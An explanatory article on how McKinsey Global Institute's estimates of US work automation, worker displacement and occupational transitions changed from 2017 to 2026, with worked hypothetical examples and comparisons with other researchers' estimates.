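# How McKinsey Global Institute automation forecasts for US work changed from 2017 to 2026

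## What McKinsey's automation figures measure

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Since January 2017 it has published estimates of how much US work could be automated, how soon that might happen, and how many workers would have to change occupations as a result.

Two of these estimates seem not to fit together, because the share of US work hours that could be automated rose by more than two-thirds while the number of people who would have to change occupation, if anything, fell. In July 2023, Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues estimated in *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023) that automation could take over about 30 percent of work hours by 2030, and they expected about 12 million changes of occupation by then. By September 2026, MGI's forecast had risen to more than half of work hours by 2035, as Estrada (2026)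 reported in *McKinsey*, for *Fortune*. But Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Workforce in motion*, the report behind that forecast, that only about 11 million workers would need a new occupation. Gioino (2026) noted in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* how close the two counts were.

Converting hours of work into numbers of people takes several steps. MGI makes assumptions at each step, and those assumptions can change from one report to the next.

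### Who makes the estimates

MGI was founded in 1990. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) reprints MGI's statement that McKinsey's partners fund all of its work and that no business or government commissions any of it. MGI's directors and partners alone decide what it publishes, and the results are free. Outside academics advise MGI, and those advising on the 2025 report included Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics.

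Even so, McKinsey has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on adopting the kind of technology whose spread the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) forecasts. MGI's *Our People* page lists a council whose members include the head of McKinsey's digital and analytics practice in Africa and a Chicago partner who helps companies use digital technologies. MGI's director and the chair of McKinsey in North America presented the 2026 findings together in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026). McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* page for executives opens with the value that organizations can gain by redesigning their work.

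This is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it doesn't make any of the numbers wrong. Many of the assumptions are judgments about the future, such as when a technology will be ready or how fast employers will buy it. A firm in McKinsey's position would probably be suited by a large estimate of automated hours, which makes redesigning a company look urgent, and a modest estimate of career changes, which makes it look bearable. The 2026 report has roughly that combination, which may also be correct.

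### Four quantities

MGI publishes figures for four different things, and news reports often swap one for another.

*Technical automation potential* is the share of current work hours that demonstrated technology could in theory automate. To estimate it, Yee and colleagues split about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 work activities, such as greeting customers. They identified the capabilities a person needs for each activity, and the level required, then compared these with what machines can already do, even if only in a laboratory. The estimate does not account for cost or whether employers want the machines.

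*Automation adoption* is the forecast share of current work hours that machines will in practice have taken over by a particular year. Ellingrud and colleagues calculate it by adding delays to the estimate of technical potential. Someone has to turn a known technology into a product that does the activity, the product has to make economic sense given the wages it would save, and employers then need time to install it. The delays can be long. Yee and colleagues point out that in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s. Technology also improves during these delays, so adoption can later exceed today's technical potential.

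These two measures are especially easy to confuse now because MGI has described both in nearly the same words. In November 2025, Yee and colleagues estimated that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of US work hours. In September 2026, MGI used "more than half" in a forecast of how much automation employers will adopt by 2035.

*Displaced work* is the labor demand that automation removes. MGI counts it in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time jobs make one FTE. The figure is gross, meaning it leaves out new demand that appears elsewhere or in the same occupation. Ramírez and colleagues put displaced work at roughly 36 million FTEs by 2035. Journalists tend to write this as "36 million jobs", which sounds like 36 million people out of work. The same model estimates that 11 million people might need a new occupation.

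*Occupational transitions* are moves that workers make to a different occupation because demand in their present one has fallen. For example, Ellingrud and colleagues count an administrative assistant who becomes an office manager, even though both occupations belong to office support, or who moves into a quite different field, such as computer systems analysis. They leave out an assistant who takes a similar job with another employer. Dividing work into more occupations would therefore produce more transitions, even if workers behaved the same way.

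MGI cannot follow individual workers, so it uses net changes in each occupation. If machines remove some of an occupation's work and economic growth creates an equal amount, that occupation adds nothing to the count.

### An office of 100 clerks

A hypothetical office shows how the four quantities relate. It employs 100 clerks who each work 40 hours a week, for a weekly total of 4,000 hours. For simplicity, they are the only clerks in the country, so the office's figures are also the occupation's.

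| Work activity | Hours a week now | Hours existing technology could do | Hours machines do in practice by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Filing and retrieving records | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Answering routine letters | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Handling complaints and unusual cases | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Training new clerks, dealing with other departments | 800 | 0 | 0 |
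| Total | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

The technical automation potential is 2,000 of the 4,000 hours, or 50 percent. The office buys software for most of the data entry and filing, but its managers do not trust the software with letters to customers. Adoption by 2035 is therefore 1,200 of the 4,000 hours, or 30 percent.

At 40 hours each, 1,200 hours is the work of 30 clerks. But the office still needs some of them to check the software's entries, correct its mistakes and deal with a backlog of complaints. If this takes 400 hours, labor demand falls by the other 800, and the displaced work is 20 FTEs. Ramírez and colleagues make the same allowance when they write that automation reduces labor demand "but not on a one-for-one basis".

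Meanwhile, the business grows, and by 2035 the extra customers bring in enough work for another 12 clerks. The office now needs 100 − 20 + 12 = 92 clerks, so eight have to find another occupation, or fewer if some were about to retire. When Ellingrud and colleagues counted the moves between 2019 and 2022, they subtracted a share of retirements from each occupation's losses. Although half of the hours were automatable, 92 of the 100 clerks are still clerks and spend much less time typing.

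The number of people who have to change occupation depends on where new jobs appear. If the same 12 jobs had appeared in a hospital instead, the economy would have had the same total number of jobs, but 20 clerks would have had to move to other occupations. MGI can therefore forecast more new demand than displaced work and still expect millions of people to change occupation.

Suppose that a later forecast raises adoption in the office from 30 to 50 percent because the managers now use the software for everything it can do. Machines then do 2,000 hours of the work. If checking and better service absorb 1,000 of these hours, the displaced work is 25 FTEs. If growth brings in work for 17 clerks instead of 12, the number of transitions is still eight, even though the share of automated hours has risen by two-thirds. MGI's forecasts could show the same pattern without any arithmetic error if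 its assumptions about saved labor and new demand changed along with its estimate of automated hours.

### Hours, jobs and "current" work

The share of hours that could be automated can differ from the share of jobs that could be. The office's 2,000 automatable hours could be half of every clerk's week, in which case a machine could not do any clerk's whole job. They could also be the entire week of 50 clerks who only enter data, file records and answer routine letters, in which case a machine could do all 50 of those jobs. The automatable share of hours is 50 percent in both cases.

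Headlines regularly present McKinsey's estimates of work hours as shares of jobs. Yee and colleagues wrote that their estimate was not a forecast of job losses, but eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs* still referred to jobs rather than hours in its title. Workplace Insight's *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent* gave a different share of US jobs for the same report. Estrada was more careful, reporting that automation could take over roughly 80 percent of current hours in office and administrative support by 2035 but that this did not mean 80 percent of the jobs would be lost.

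MGI's percentages are shares of current hours, meaning the paid hours that people work today. They leave out housework and other unpaid work, tasks that do not exist yet, and the hours that a growing economy adds to existing tasks. If machines take over half of current hours by 2035, people could still work about as many hours as now, but spend more of them on tasks that hardly anyone does today.

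### Scenarios, midpoints and ranges

MGI's forecasts come from scenarios. A scenario is a set of assumptions, for instance about how soon a technology arrives and how fast employers install it, together with the numbers that follow from them. Ellingrud and colleagues used an early and a late adoption scenario from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, which had come out a month before. In the late scenario, automation takes over 3.7 percent of US work hours by 2030, and in the early one 55.3 percent. The midpoint scenario is the plain average:

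(3.7 + 55.3) / 2 = 29.5 percent

The "30 percent" that the news reported is 29.5 percent, the average of the top and bottom of the range. The top is about fifteen times the bottom, and in a footnote Ellingrud and colleagues called the range very wide. Nothing in the calculation shows that 29.5 percent is more likely than 20 or 40 percent.

In 2026 Ramírez and colleagues based their main figures on a base scenario, a central set of assumptions. They estimated 11 million transitions, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how strongly it affects labor demand. The 2023 figure of 12 million falls well within that range, so the difference between 12 and 11 million is too small to mean much. The count's stability does need explaining, because the hours rose so much over the same period. Ramírez and colleagues also caution that their figures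 are model outputs, not observed changes.

### The reports in order

Ellingrud and colleagues described their basic method as consistent with MGI's work since 2017, apart from additions and refinements. The estimates come from these reports:

- January 2017: *A future that works: Automation, employment, and productivity*
- November 2017 (the full report carries the date December): *Jobs lost, jobs gained: Workforce transitions in a time of automation*
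- July 2019: *The future of work in America: People and places, today and tomorrow*
- February 2021: *The future of work after COVID-19*
- June 2023: *The economic potential of generative AI**: The next productivity frontier*
- July 2023: *Generative AI and the future of work in America*
- May 2024: *A new future of work*
- November 2025: *Agents, robots, and us**: Skill partnerships in the age of AI*
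- September 2026: *Workforce in motion**: Skills and pathways to future jobs in the United States*

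## The January 2017 report: half of work activities automated by about 2055

MGI published *A future that works*, the first full report in the series, in January 2017. It had been releasing parts of the research since November 2015, when the firm's magazine, McKinsey Quarterly, published an estimate that existing technology could do 45 percent of the work activities in the US economy. The full report put the technical potential for automation in the US at 46 percent of working time. It also forecast that machines would be doing half of the world's present work by about 2055. To forecast that date, MGI had to add a model of automation adoption to its model of technical potential.

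### Scoring activities by the capabilities they need

MGI scored activities because most occupations combine work that machines do well with work they do badly. It took its list of about 2,000 activities from O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. MGI used O*NET and US Bureau of Labor Statistics data to estimate how much time Americans spend on each activity, according to *Where machines could replace humans*, a 2016 McKinsey Quarterly article with interim results.

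The next step was a list of 18 human capabilities. Kane (2017), in *A future that works*, a McKinsey slide deck with the same title as the report, sorted them into five groups:

- Sensory perception
- Cognitive capabilities: retrieving information, recognizing known patterns, generating new patterns, logical reasoning, planning, creativity, presenting results, and coordinating with others
- Natural language: understanding it and producing it
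- Social and emotional capabilities: sensing emotions, reasoning about them, and responding suitably
- Physical capabilities: fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation, and mobility

For each activity, MGI judged which of these capabilities a worker needs and at what level, measured against human performance. An activity might need the skill of a median person in one capability and of someone in the top quarter in another. MGI required a higher level for work in unpredictable surroundings. Making hotel beds is an example, because guests leave pillows and clothes in different places.

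MGI then rated existing technology on the same scale. A machine can do an activity only if technology reaches the required level in every capability the activity needs. The hours spent on activities that pass this test make up the technical automation potential.

### A retail salesperson's week

Retail salespeople are a good example because their work includes activities from all five groups. The activities in the table come from Kane and McKinsey Quarterly, but the shares of the week and the verdicts are hypothetical.

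| Activity | Share of the week | Main capabilities needed | Could technology do it in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing sales | 22% | Retrieving information, recognizing known patterns | Yes |
| Setting up displays | 15% | Motor skills in a predictable setting | Yes |
| Keeping sales records | 10% | Retrieving information, presenting results | Yes |
| Answering questions about products | 25% | Understanding language, social reasoning | No |
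| Demonstrating products | 12% | Fine motor skills, sensing a customer's reaction | No |
| Greeting customers | 8% | Social and emotional sensing | No |
| Cleaning around customers | 8% | Navigation and mobility in an unpredictable setting | No |

The first three activities pass and take up 47 percent of the week, the share McKinsey Quarterly gave for the real occupation. The share was 86 percent for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the same sector, who spend most of their time on records and calculations and rarely need to work out what a customer wants.

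In this example, answering questions fails the test because a computer in 2017 could not follow ordinary conversation as well as a median person or judge which color would suit someone. It could only handle simpler requests, such as looking up the price of a shoe. Better language skills alone would not be enough to automate this activity. MGI estimated that if machines understood language as well as a median person, the automatable share of all retail work would rise only from 53 to 60 percent.

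### 46 percent of hours and 51 percent of activities

MGI sorted the 2,000 activities into seven types. The full report gave the time US workers spend on each type and the share of that time machines could take over. Multiplying the two gives each type's contribution to the national figure.

| Type of activity | Share of US working time | Automatable share of that time | Contribution (percentage points) |
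|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 81% | 14.6 |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% | 11.0 |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% | 10.9 |
| Dealing with customers and other outsiders | 16% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Applying expertise | 14% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Managing and developing people | 7% | 9% | 0.6 |
| All activities | 100% | 46% | 46.0 |

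(The contributions do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

*Harnessing automation for a future that works*, the McKinsey Global Institute's summary of the report, states that the most susceptible activities make up 51 percent of activities in the US economy and account for almost $2.7 trillion in wages. The 51 percent is the sum of the first three rows (18, 16 and 17) and covers all the time that Americans spend on these three types of work. Machines could do about 72 percent of that work, or 36.5 of the 51 points, so the 51 percent is not the US automation potential, though readers can easily mistake it for that. The $2.7 trillion likewise includes wages for the part of the work that machines could not do.

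The same summary gives a third figure, for the whole world. MGI estimated that existing technology could do about half of all paid work activities, for which employers paid almost $15 trillion in wages.

Very few occupations came out as fully automatable. The report gave the share as less than 5 percent, and Kane plotted the detailed results for 820 US occupations:

| Automatable share of the occupation's activities | Share of occupations |
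|---|---|
| More than 10% | 91% |
| More than 30% | 62% |
| More than 50% | 42% |
| More than 70% | 26% |
| More than 90% | 8% |
| 100% | 1% |

One percent of the 820 occupations is about eight, including sewing machine operators. Psychiatrists and legislators were at the other end. MGI based its statement that about 60 percent of occupations have at least 30 percent of their activities open to automation on the 62 percent figure. The table counts each occupation once, so one with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with several million.

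Automation potential also varied widely within sectors. McKinsey Quarterly put it at 73 percent in accommodation and food service and 59 percent in manufacturing, but within manufacturing it was 90 percent for welders and below 30 percent for customer service representatives. Education had the lowest potential, at 27 percent, and much of that was in the work of janitors, cooks and administrative assistants. Some of the work of well-paid people could also be automated, since those earning more than $200,000 a year spent 31 percent of their time collecting and processing data.

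An occupation can also grow after machines take over part of it. In the 1980s, barcode scanners and the systems connected to them cut labor costs per US grocery store by an estimated 4.5 percent. Stores still needed cashiers, and the number of cashiers grew by an average of more than 2 percent a year between 1980 and 2013.

### From technical potential to the 2055 date

To forecast when employers would adopt all this technology, MGI modeled four stages for each activity:

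1. *Technical feasibility.* MGI estimated when technology would reach each level of each capability. An activity becomes feasible when the last capability that it needs arrives.
2. *Development of solutions.* Engineers have to combine the capabilities into a product that does this particular activity. A robot usually takes them longer than a piece of software.
3. *Cost against wages.* Employers start to buy once the product costs no more than the labor it replaces. In 2016 restaurant cooks earned about $10 an hour, and McKinsey Quarterly doubted that savings on wages alone would justify a cooking robot. Software that does a bookkeeper's work needs little more than a basic computer.
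4. *Spread.* Employers do not all buy at once. MGI looked at how earlier technologies had spread and found that they took between about 8 and 28 years to get from the market to nearly everyone who would use them.

In the fourth stage, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. A few employers try the product first, many others copy them, and the last ones hold out for years. The Bass model, a standard formula for forecasting sales of new products, produces a curve of this kind. If F is the share of eventual users who already have the product, then

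dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where p is the rate at which people adopt without any example to follow, and q is how strongly existing users influence the rest. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year, for instance, about 6 percent have the product after three years, half after nine, and 90 percent after a little more than 14.

MGI ran its model with an early and a late set of assumptions. The hypothetical dates below, for a machine that answers customers' questions, show why the two sets produce such different forecasts.

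| Stage | Early scenario | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Technology understands customers well enough | 2025 | 2040 |
| A company sells the first product | 2027 | 2046 |
| The product costs no more than wages | 2027 | 2052 |
| Half of employers use it | 2033 | 2067 |

The gap between the early and late scenarios grows from 15 years for the technology to 34 years for its use, because each later stage in the late scenario starts later and takes longer.

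MGI added up the results for all activities in 46 countries, which had about 80 percent of the global labor force, according to Kane's slides. Machines would be doing half of the work done at the time of the report by about 2035 in the earliest scenario and around 2075 in the latest. MGI gave its forecast as the midpoint, 2055, give or take 20 years.

The 20 years are the distance from the midpoint to either scenario, not a statistical margin of error. MGI combined all the fast assumptions in one scenario and all the slow ones in the other. A mixture, such as quick technical progress and slow purchasing, would give a date in between.

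The 2055 date is also for the whole world. Machines become worth buying sooner where wages are high, so the same model would probably reach the halfway point earlier for the United States. Comparing 2055 with MGI's later US forecasts therefore means comparing the global workforce with the US workforce.

Some influences are hard to include in such a model. McKinsey Quarterly gave the example of a robot that could do some of a nurse's tasks, but many patients might not accept it because they expect human contact. Regulation could also cause delays. The S-shaped curve accounts for such resistance only to the extent that earlier technologies met it too. In the other direction, employers may buy a machine because it makes fewer mistakes or raises output, even if it saves little on wages. McKinsey Quarterly noted that these benefits are often larger than the savings on labor.

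MGI also used the scenarios to estimate that automation would add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth between 2015 and 2065, compared with 0.6 for information technology between 1995 and 2005 and 0.3 for the steam engine between 1850 and 1910. For the years up to 2030, Kane's range was 0.3 to 2.2 points. The range is wider for the shorter period because a ten-year delay removes most of the effect from a 15-year period but only a small part from a 50-year one. MGI assumed that everyone displaced by automation would find other work, and did not count displaced workers until its next report, later in 2017.

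### Why other researchers found 47 percent and 9 percent

Before MGI's report, the best-known estimate of this kind came from Frey and Osborne (2013). *The Future of Employment* found that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers. That is almost the same as MGI's 46 percent, but Frey and Osborne counted jobs rather than hours and judged each occupation as a whole.

Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they decided whether computers could take over all of the tasks in each. They then trained a Gaussian process classifier on nine O*NET ratings of job requirements that were difficult for computers, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. This statistical method learned from the 70 labeled occupations and estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne called an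 occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 percent, and counted everyone who worked in it. They suggested that automation might take a decade or two, but gave no specific date.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave retail salespeople a 92 percent probability of automation, so it included all of them in the 47 percent of US jobs it classed as high risk. MGI estimated that machines could do 47 percent of the work in the same occupation, which would leave each salesperson with a little over half of the present job.

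Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected to treating everyone in an occupation alike. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Only 4 percent of retail salespeople did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The share was 24 percent among bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, an occupation that Frey and Osborne had given a 98 percent probability of automation.

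The three economists worked out how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to the tasks that individual workers reported, then used this relationship to estimate a new probability for each worker. They kept the 70 percent threshold. On average across 21 OECD countries, 9 percent of jobs were above it, the same share as in the United States.

The estimate fell from 47 to 9 percent mainly because many workers in high-risk occupations also do things that are difficult for computers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn took their view of the technology from Frey and Osborne, so the drop does not reflect a lower opinion of it. Their statistical method probably contributed too, because estimates from a model like theirs tend to bunch toward the middle, which leaves fewer jobs above a high threshold.

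MGI added up hours of work, so it didn't have to choose a cutoff for counting a job as automatable. Counting jobs requires a cutoff, and the same scores can give a large or small number depending on the cutoff. In Kane's figures, 42 percent of occupations are more than half automatable, but only 8 percent are more than 90 percent automatable.

The objection about differences between workers still partly applies to MGI, because it used one mix of activities for everyone in an occupation. This has little effect on an estimate of total hours if the mix is right on average. It matters more for a count of workers, which depends on whose hours are automated.

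### How far the scores depend on expert judgment

No standard test measures whether a machine matches the median person at social reasoning, or how much social reasoning a salesperson needs, so people have to judge both. Critics can fairly object that the resulting estimates are precise figures based on opinions. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent depends on 70 yes-or-no decisions, which their classifier extended to the other 632 occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn relied on the same decisions. MGI had far more to decide, with about 2,000 activities and 18 capabilities, or some 36,000 possible combinations.

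Because the total combines many judgments, some mistakes have little effect on it. If MGI slightly overestimated how easy it is to automate packing boxes and slightly underestimated it for stocking shelves, the two errors would roughly cancel out. Mistakes about the technology are more serious because there are only 18 capabilities, and a wrong rating for one affects every activity that needs it.

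A different judgment about machines' language ability alone could change MGI's headline figure by more than a quarter. In MGI's 2015 results, as reported in McKinsey Quarterly, the automatable share of US work activities would rise from 45 to 58 percent if machines understood language as well as the median person. In finance and insurance, it would rise from 43 to 66 percent. If machines could handle unpredictable settings as easily as predictable ones, the automatable share of physical work in unpredictable settings would rise from 25 to 67 percent. This type of work takes up 12 percent of US working time, so the national total would rise by about five points.

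MGI based its estimate of current potential only on technology that someone had already demonstrated. It also argued that assessing individual activities gives the most accurate results. This approach has some merit, because it is much easier to agree on whether software can read an invoice than on whether it can replace an accountant. It is less convincing for an activity such as advising a customer, because experts can watch the same demonstration and still disagree about whether the machine advises as well as a median salesperson.

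MGI expressed its uncertainty about the future as a range of 40 years between its earliest and latest dates. A range that wide allows for a good deal of disagreement among experts, but it can still be wrong if most of them make the same mistake. In 2016 McKinsey Quarterly classed coding software and writing promotional materials as applying expertise, which it listed among the hardest kinds of work to automate, with an automation potential of 18 percent. Generative AI later raised that figure by 34 percentage points, according to McKinsey's *Automatic for the people*, and MGI brought forward its dates for several capabilities.

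The machines of 2016 could not write software from a plain-English description, so the increase is not evidence that MGI misjudged them. But the scores were a poor guide to which kinds of work would stay hard to automate. Applying expertise had the second-lowest potential of the seven types, above only managing people, so a reader of the 2017 report could reasonably have expected it to be among the last to change.

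## From hours to displaced workers, December 2017 to 2021

The McKinsey Global Institute's (MGI) January 2017 report measured automation in hours of work and assumed that everyone it displaced would find other work. MGI's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) replaced this assumption with a model of where that work would come from. It covered 46 countries that produce almost 90 percent of global GDP. For six of them, including the United States, MGI estimated the net change in employment in more than 800 occupations.

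MGI kept its January estimates of what existing technology could do. The December figures look different because MGI now asked how much of present work machines would be doing by 2030, rather than when they would be doing half of it. It also asked how much new demand for labor there would be by then.

### How much work machines would do by 2030

For the 2030 estimates, MGI again ran its adoption model with an early and a late set of assumptions. Machines take over almost none of the world's work by 2030 in the late scenario and 30 percent in the early one, with a midpoint of 15 percent. The late scenario is so low because 2030 was only 14 years from the starting point of 2016. If a technology takes ten years to become good enough and several more to become a product, hardly any employers will have it by then.

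The midpoint varied a good deal between countries, mainly because of wages.

| Country | Share of work hours automated by 2030, midpoint scenario |
|---|---|
| India | 9% |
| China | 16% |
| United States | 23% |
| Germany | 24% |
| Japan | 26% |

The US figure of 23 percent is half of the 46 percent that MGI considered technically possible. In the fastest scenario, US adoption reaches a little over 40 percent by 2030, so employers would be automating nearly as many hours as 2017 technology could handle in theory. Machines would improve over those 14 years, but adoption would still be very fast compared with the 8 to 28 years that MGI found earlier technologies took to spread.

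The McKinsey Global Institute wrote that it did not intend the scenarios as forecasts and called them "necessarily incomplete". But it used the midpoint for most of its results, so readers could easily take 15 percent, or 23 percent for the United States, as a prediction.

### One automated hour counted as one displaced hour

MGI's next step was to turn the automated hours into jobs. It used "jobs" as shorthand for full-time equivalents, and included freelancers and contractors as well as employees. The conversion can be written as

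displaced work = share of hours automated × size of the workforce in 2030

MGI expected a global workforce of 2.66 billion in 2030. At the midpoint, 15 percent of that workforce is 399 million, and MGI reported 400 million displaced workers. In the fastest scenario, 30 percent is 798 million, and MGI reported 800 million. The numbers match so closely that MGI must have counted every hour of work machines take over as an hour of labor employers stop needing.

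The US figures follow the same rule. MGI estimated that automation would displace 39 million FTEs of work at the midpoint and about 73 million in the fastest scenario. Dividing 39 million by 23 percent gives about 170 million, roughly the US workforce that MGI expected for 2030.

MGI therefore counted each automated hour as an hour of displaced work. The total was not a count of net job losses, because MGI had not yet added new demand for labor. Headlines about 73 million US jobs disappearing used the gross figure from the fastest scenario.

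The one-for-one rule probably overstates displacement because it doesn't account for saved hours that workers spend on other parts of the job, as the clerks who checked the software's entries did. MGI later stopped assuming that every automated hour reduces labor demand, so its displacement figures from different years are hard to compare.

The percentage describes the activities that people were doing in 2016, but it is multiplied by the workforce of 2030, which includes people who had not yet started work. Some of the 39 million displaced US jobs are therefore jobs that did not exist in 2017 and that employers would have created by 2030 without automation.

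### Where the new work would come from

MGI estimated new demand from seven trends. It put most of them in a *trendline* scenario, in which countries keep spending and investing much as they had been. A *step-up* scenario adds demand that depends on deliberate choices, such as a government deciding to rebuild its roads. The table gives the upper end of MGI's global estimates for 2016 to 2030, in millions of FTEs, with investment in infrastructure and buildings combined.

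| Source of demand | Trendline | Added by step-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes, including more spending on health and education | 365 | 0 |
| Health care for aging populations | 85 | 0 |
| Infrastructure and buildings | 80 | 200 |
| Developing and installing technology | 50 | 0 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 10 | 10 |
| Paying for work that families now do unpaid | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 590 | 300 |

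The lower ends add up to 390 million in the trendline scenario and a further 165 million in the step-up scenario.

Rising incomes account for most of the trendline demand. When households have more money, they buy more food, clothes, phones and travel, which creates work for the people who make and sell them. MGI expected much of this growth to come from developing countries, where hundreds of millions of people would be able to afford such goods for the first time. US workers would benefit only partly, for instance through exports. Aging matters more in rich countries, because an older population needs more nurses, home health aides and doctors. MGI had rated much of their work as difficult to automate.

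The last row of the table covers work that people already do without pay. When a parent takes a job and sends a child to a nursery, a nursery teacher is paid for care that the parent used to provide for free. Demand for labor rises even though the amount of child care stays the same.

In the midpoint adoption scenario, automation displaces 400 million FTEs of work and the trendline scenario adds 390 to 590 million, so new demand roughly matches or exceeds the loss. In the fastest adoption scenario, automation displaces 800 million FTEs, which is more than the trendline scenario adds. Only the upper part of the combined range, 555 to 890 million, would be enough to offset that. MGI therefore suggested that some advanced economies might need extra investment in infrastructure and construction to avoid a shortage of jobs.

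The seven trends leave out occupations that do not exist yet. The economist Jeffrey Lin found that 0.56 percent of new US jobs each year are in new occupations, and MGI used this to estimate that 8 to 9 percent of the 2030 workforce would be in occupations that nobody had in 2016. MGI did not add these jobs to its demand totals, so those totals may be somewhat low.

MGI also used history to argue that demand would appear. It estimated that the personal computer had created 15.8 million more US jobs than it had eliminated since 1980, about 90 percent of them in occupations that use computers in other industries, such as call center representatives and financial analysts. US employment and productivity had also both grown over every ten-year period since 1960. This history is good evidence that labor-saving technology has been compatible with growing employment, but weaker evidence for particular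 numbers such as 85 million jobs from aging, which depend on how much governments and families will be willing to pay for care.

The two halves of the model are also connected, because automation raises productivity and incomes, and higher incomes create some of the new demand. If employers adopted machines much faster, incomes would probably grow faster too, at least for the people who kept their jobs or owned the machines. But MGI used the same trendline scenario to count occupational changes at all three speeds of adoption. This may overstate how many people would have to change occupations in the fastest scenario and understate how many would in the slowest.

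### Counting the people who have to move

MGI sorted occupations into broad categories, such as office support, builders and care providers. It then compared the work displaced in each category with the new demand there to estimate how many people would have to move to another category.

For one category, the number who leave is

workers who leave = displaced work − new demand, or zero if new demand is larger

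and the national count is the sum over all categories. The following hypothetical economy has three categories, and its figures are in thousands of FTEs.

| Category | New demand | Displaced, midpoint | Have to leave, midpoint | Displaced, fastest | Have to leave, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office support | 30 | 80 | 50 | 140 | 110 |
| Builders | 50 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Care providers | 90 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
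| Total | 170 | 130 | 50 | 240 | 120 |

At the midpoint, 50,000 office workers have to find other work, although the economy as a whole adds more work than automation removes. In the fastest scenario, displaced work rises by 85 percent, but the number of people who have to leave more than doubles, to 120,000, because new demand is no higher than at the midpoint, where it offset much of the displacement. Care providers have room for only 50,000 of them, so the other 70,000 would be out of work unless the economy grew faster.

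MGI's own results have the same shape, as the next table shows in millions.

| | World, midpoint | World, fastest | US, midpoint | US, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced work (FTEs) | 400 | 800 | 39 | 73 |
| Workers who have to change occupational category | 75 | 375 | 16 | 54 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 19% | 47% | 41% | 74% |

When displaced work doubles, the global number of workers who have to change category increases fivefold. In the United States, displaced work does not quite double, and the number who have to change category more than triples, from about a tenth of the workforce to about a third. The US shares are higher than the global ones partly because high wages lead to more automation and partly because developing countries get more of the new demand.

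Between the midpoint and the fastest scenario, displaced work in the US rises by 34 million, but the number of workers who have to change occupations rises by 38 million. With the same new demand in both scenarios, the second increase could not be larger than the first. MGI may have changed another assumption besides the speed of automation, or it may have counted workers and FTEs differently.

MGI presented these results as ranges, 75 to 375 million people for the world and 16 to 54 million for the United States. The lower number in each range comes from the midpoint scenario, not the slowest. In the slowest scenario, fewer than 10 million people worldwide would have to change category, so the full global range runs from under 10 million to 375 million.

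Using broad categories also lowered MGI's 2017 count, which left out moves within a category, such as from filing clerk to payroll clerk. MGI's later reports include those moves.

### How quickly displaced workers find new jobs

The count covers the whole period up to 2030, but the effect on wages and unemployment depends on how long each person is out of work. MGI concluded that the economy could stay at full employment only if most displaced workers found new work within a year. If they took longer, more people would be between jobs at any one time, and the competition for openings would hold down wages.

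The effect of displacement on unemployment depends on how long workers take to find new jobs. If 39 million workers are displaced evenly over 14 years, about 2.8 million lose their work each year. About 1.4 million would be unemployed at any time if each took six months to find another job. If each took two years, the number would be 5.6 million, or more than 3 percent of a workforce of 170 million. The real number would be lower because many displaced full-time equivalents are parts of jobs whose holders never become unemployed.

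MGI also wrote that the coming transitions could match or exceed the moves out of farming and manufacturing. Its figures allow a rough comparison of their speed. Agriculture's share of US employment fell from 60 percent in 1850 to less than 5 percent in 1970, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Manufacturing's share fell from 26 percent in 1960 to below 10 percent in 2017, or about 0.3 points a year. In the 2017 midpoint scenario, about 10 percent of the US workforce changes category in 14 years, or 0.7 points a year. In the fastest scenario, the rate is about 2.3 points a year.

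The midpoint is therefore somewhat faster than the decline of farming, and the fastest scenario is about five times as fast. The comparison is inexact because the farming figure measures a falling share of employment, while MGI's counts people who change work. Farming also shrank largely because farmers' children took other jobs. Fourteen years is too short for this to help much, and most of the people who have to move would be in mid-career. The historical record MGI cited also includes the Industrial Revolution in England, when average real wages stagnated for decades while productivity rose.

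MGI expected US labor demand to grow most in high-wage occupations and shrink in middle-wage ones, assuming each occupation's wages stayed the same relative to others. A middle-wage office worker would then have to train for a better-paid occupation or accept a worse-paid one.

### The 2019 report: the same automation, county by county

The 2017 count treated the United States as one labor market, in which a new job in Texas made up for one lost in Ohio. In July 2019, MGI's *The future of work in America* broke the country down into more than 3,000 counties and 315 cities. It kept the midpoint scenario for automation, so its estimates of the technology and the speed of adoption had changed little.

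The national displacement rate stayed at about 23 percent of work. MGI applied its results for each occupation to the mix of occupations in each place and group of workers. A county with many factory and food service workers therefore gets a higher rate than one with many teachers and managers, even if its employers are no more eager to automate. The estimated rate was 25.5 percent for Hispanic workers and 23.1 percent for Black workers, and slightly lower for white and Asian American workers. About 14.7 million of the displaced workers would be under 34 and about 11.5 million over 50.

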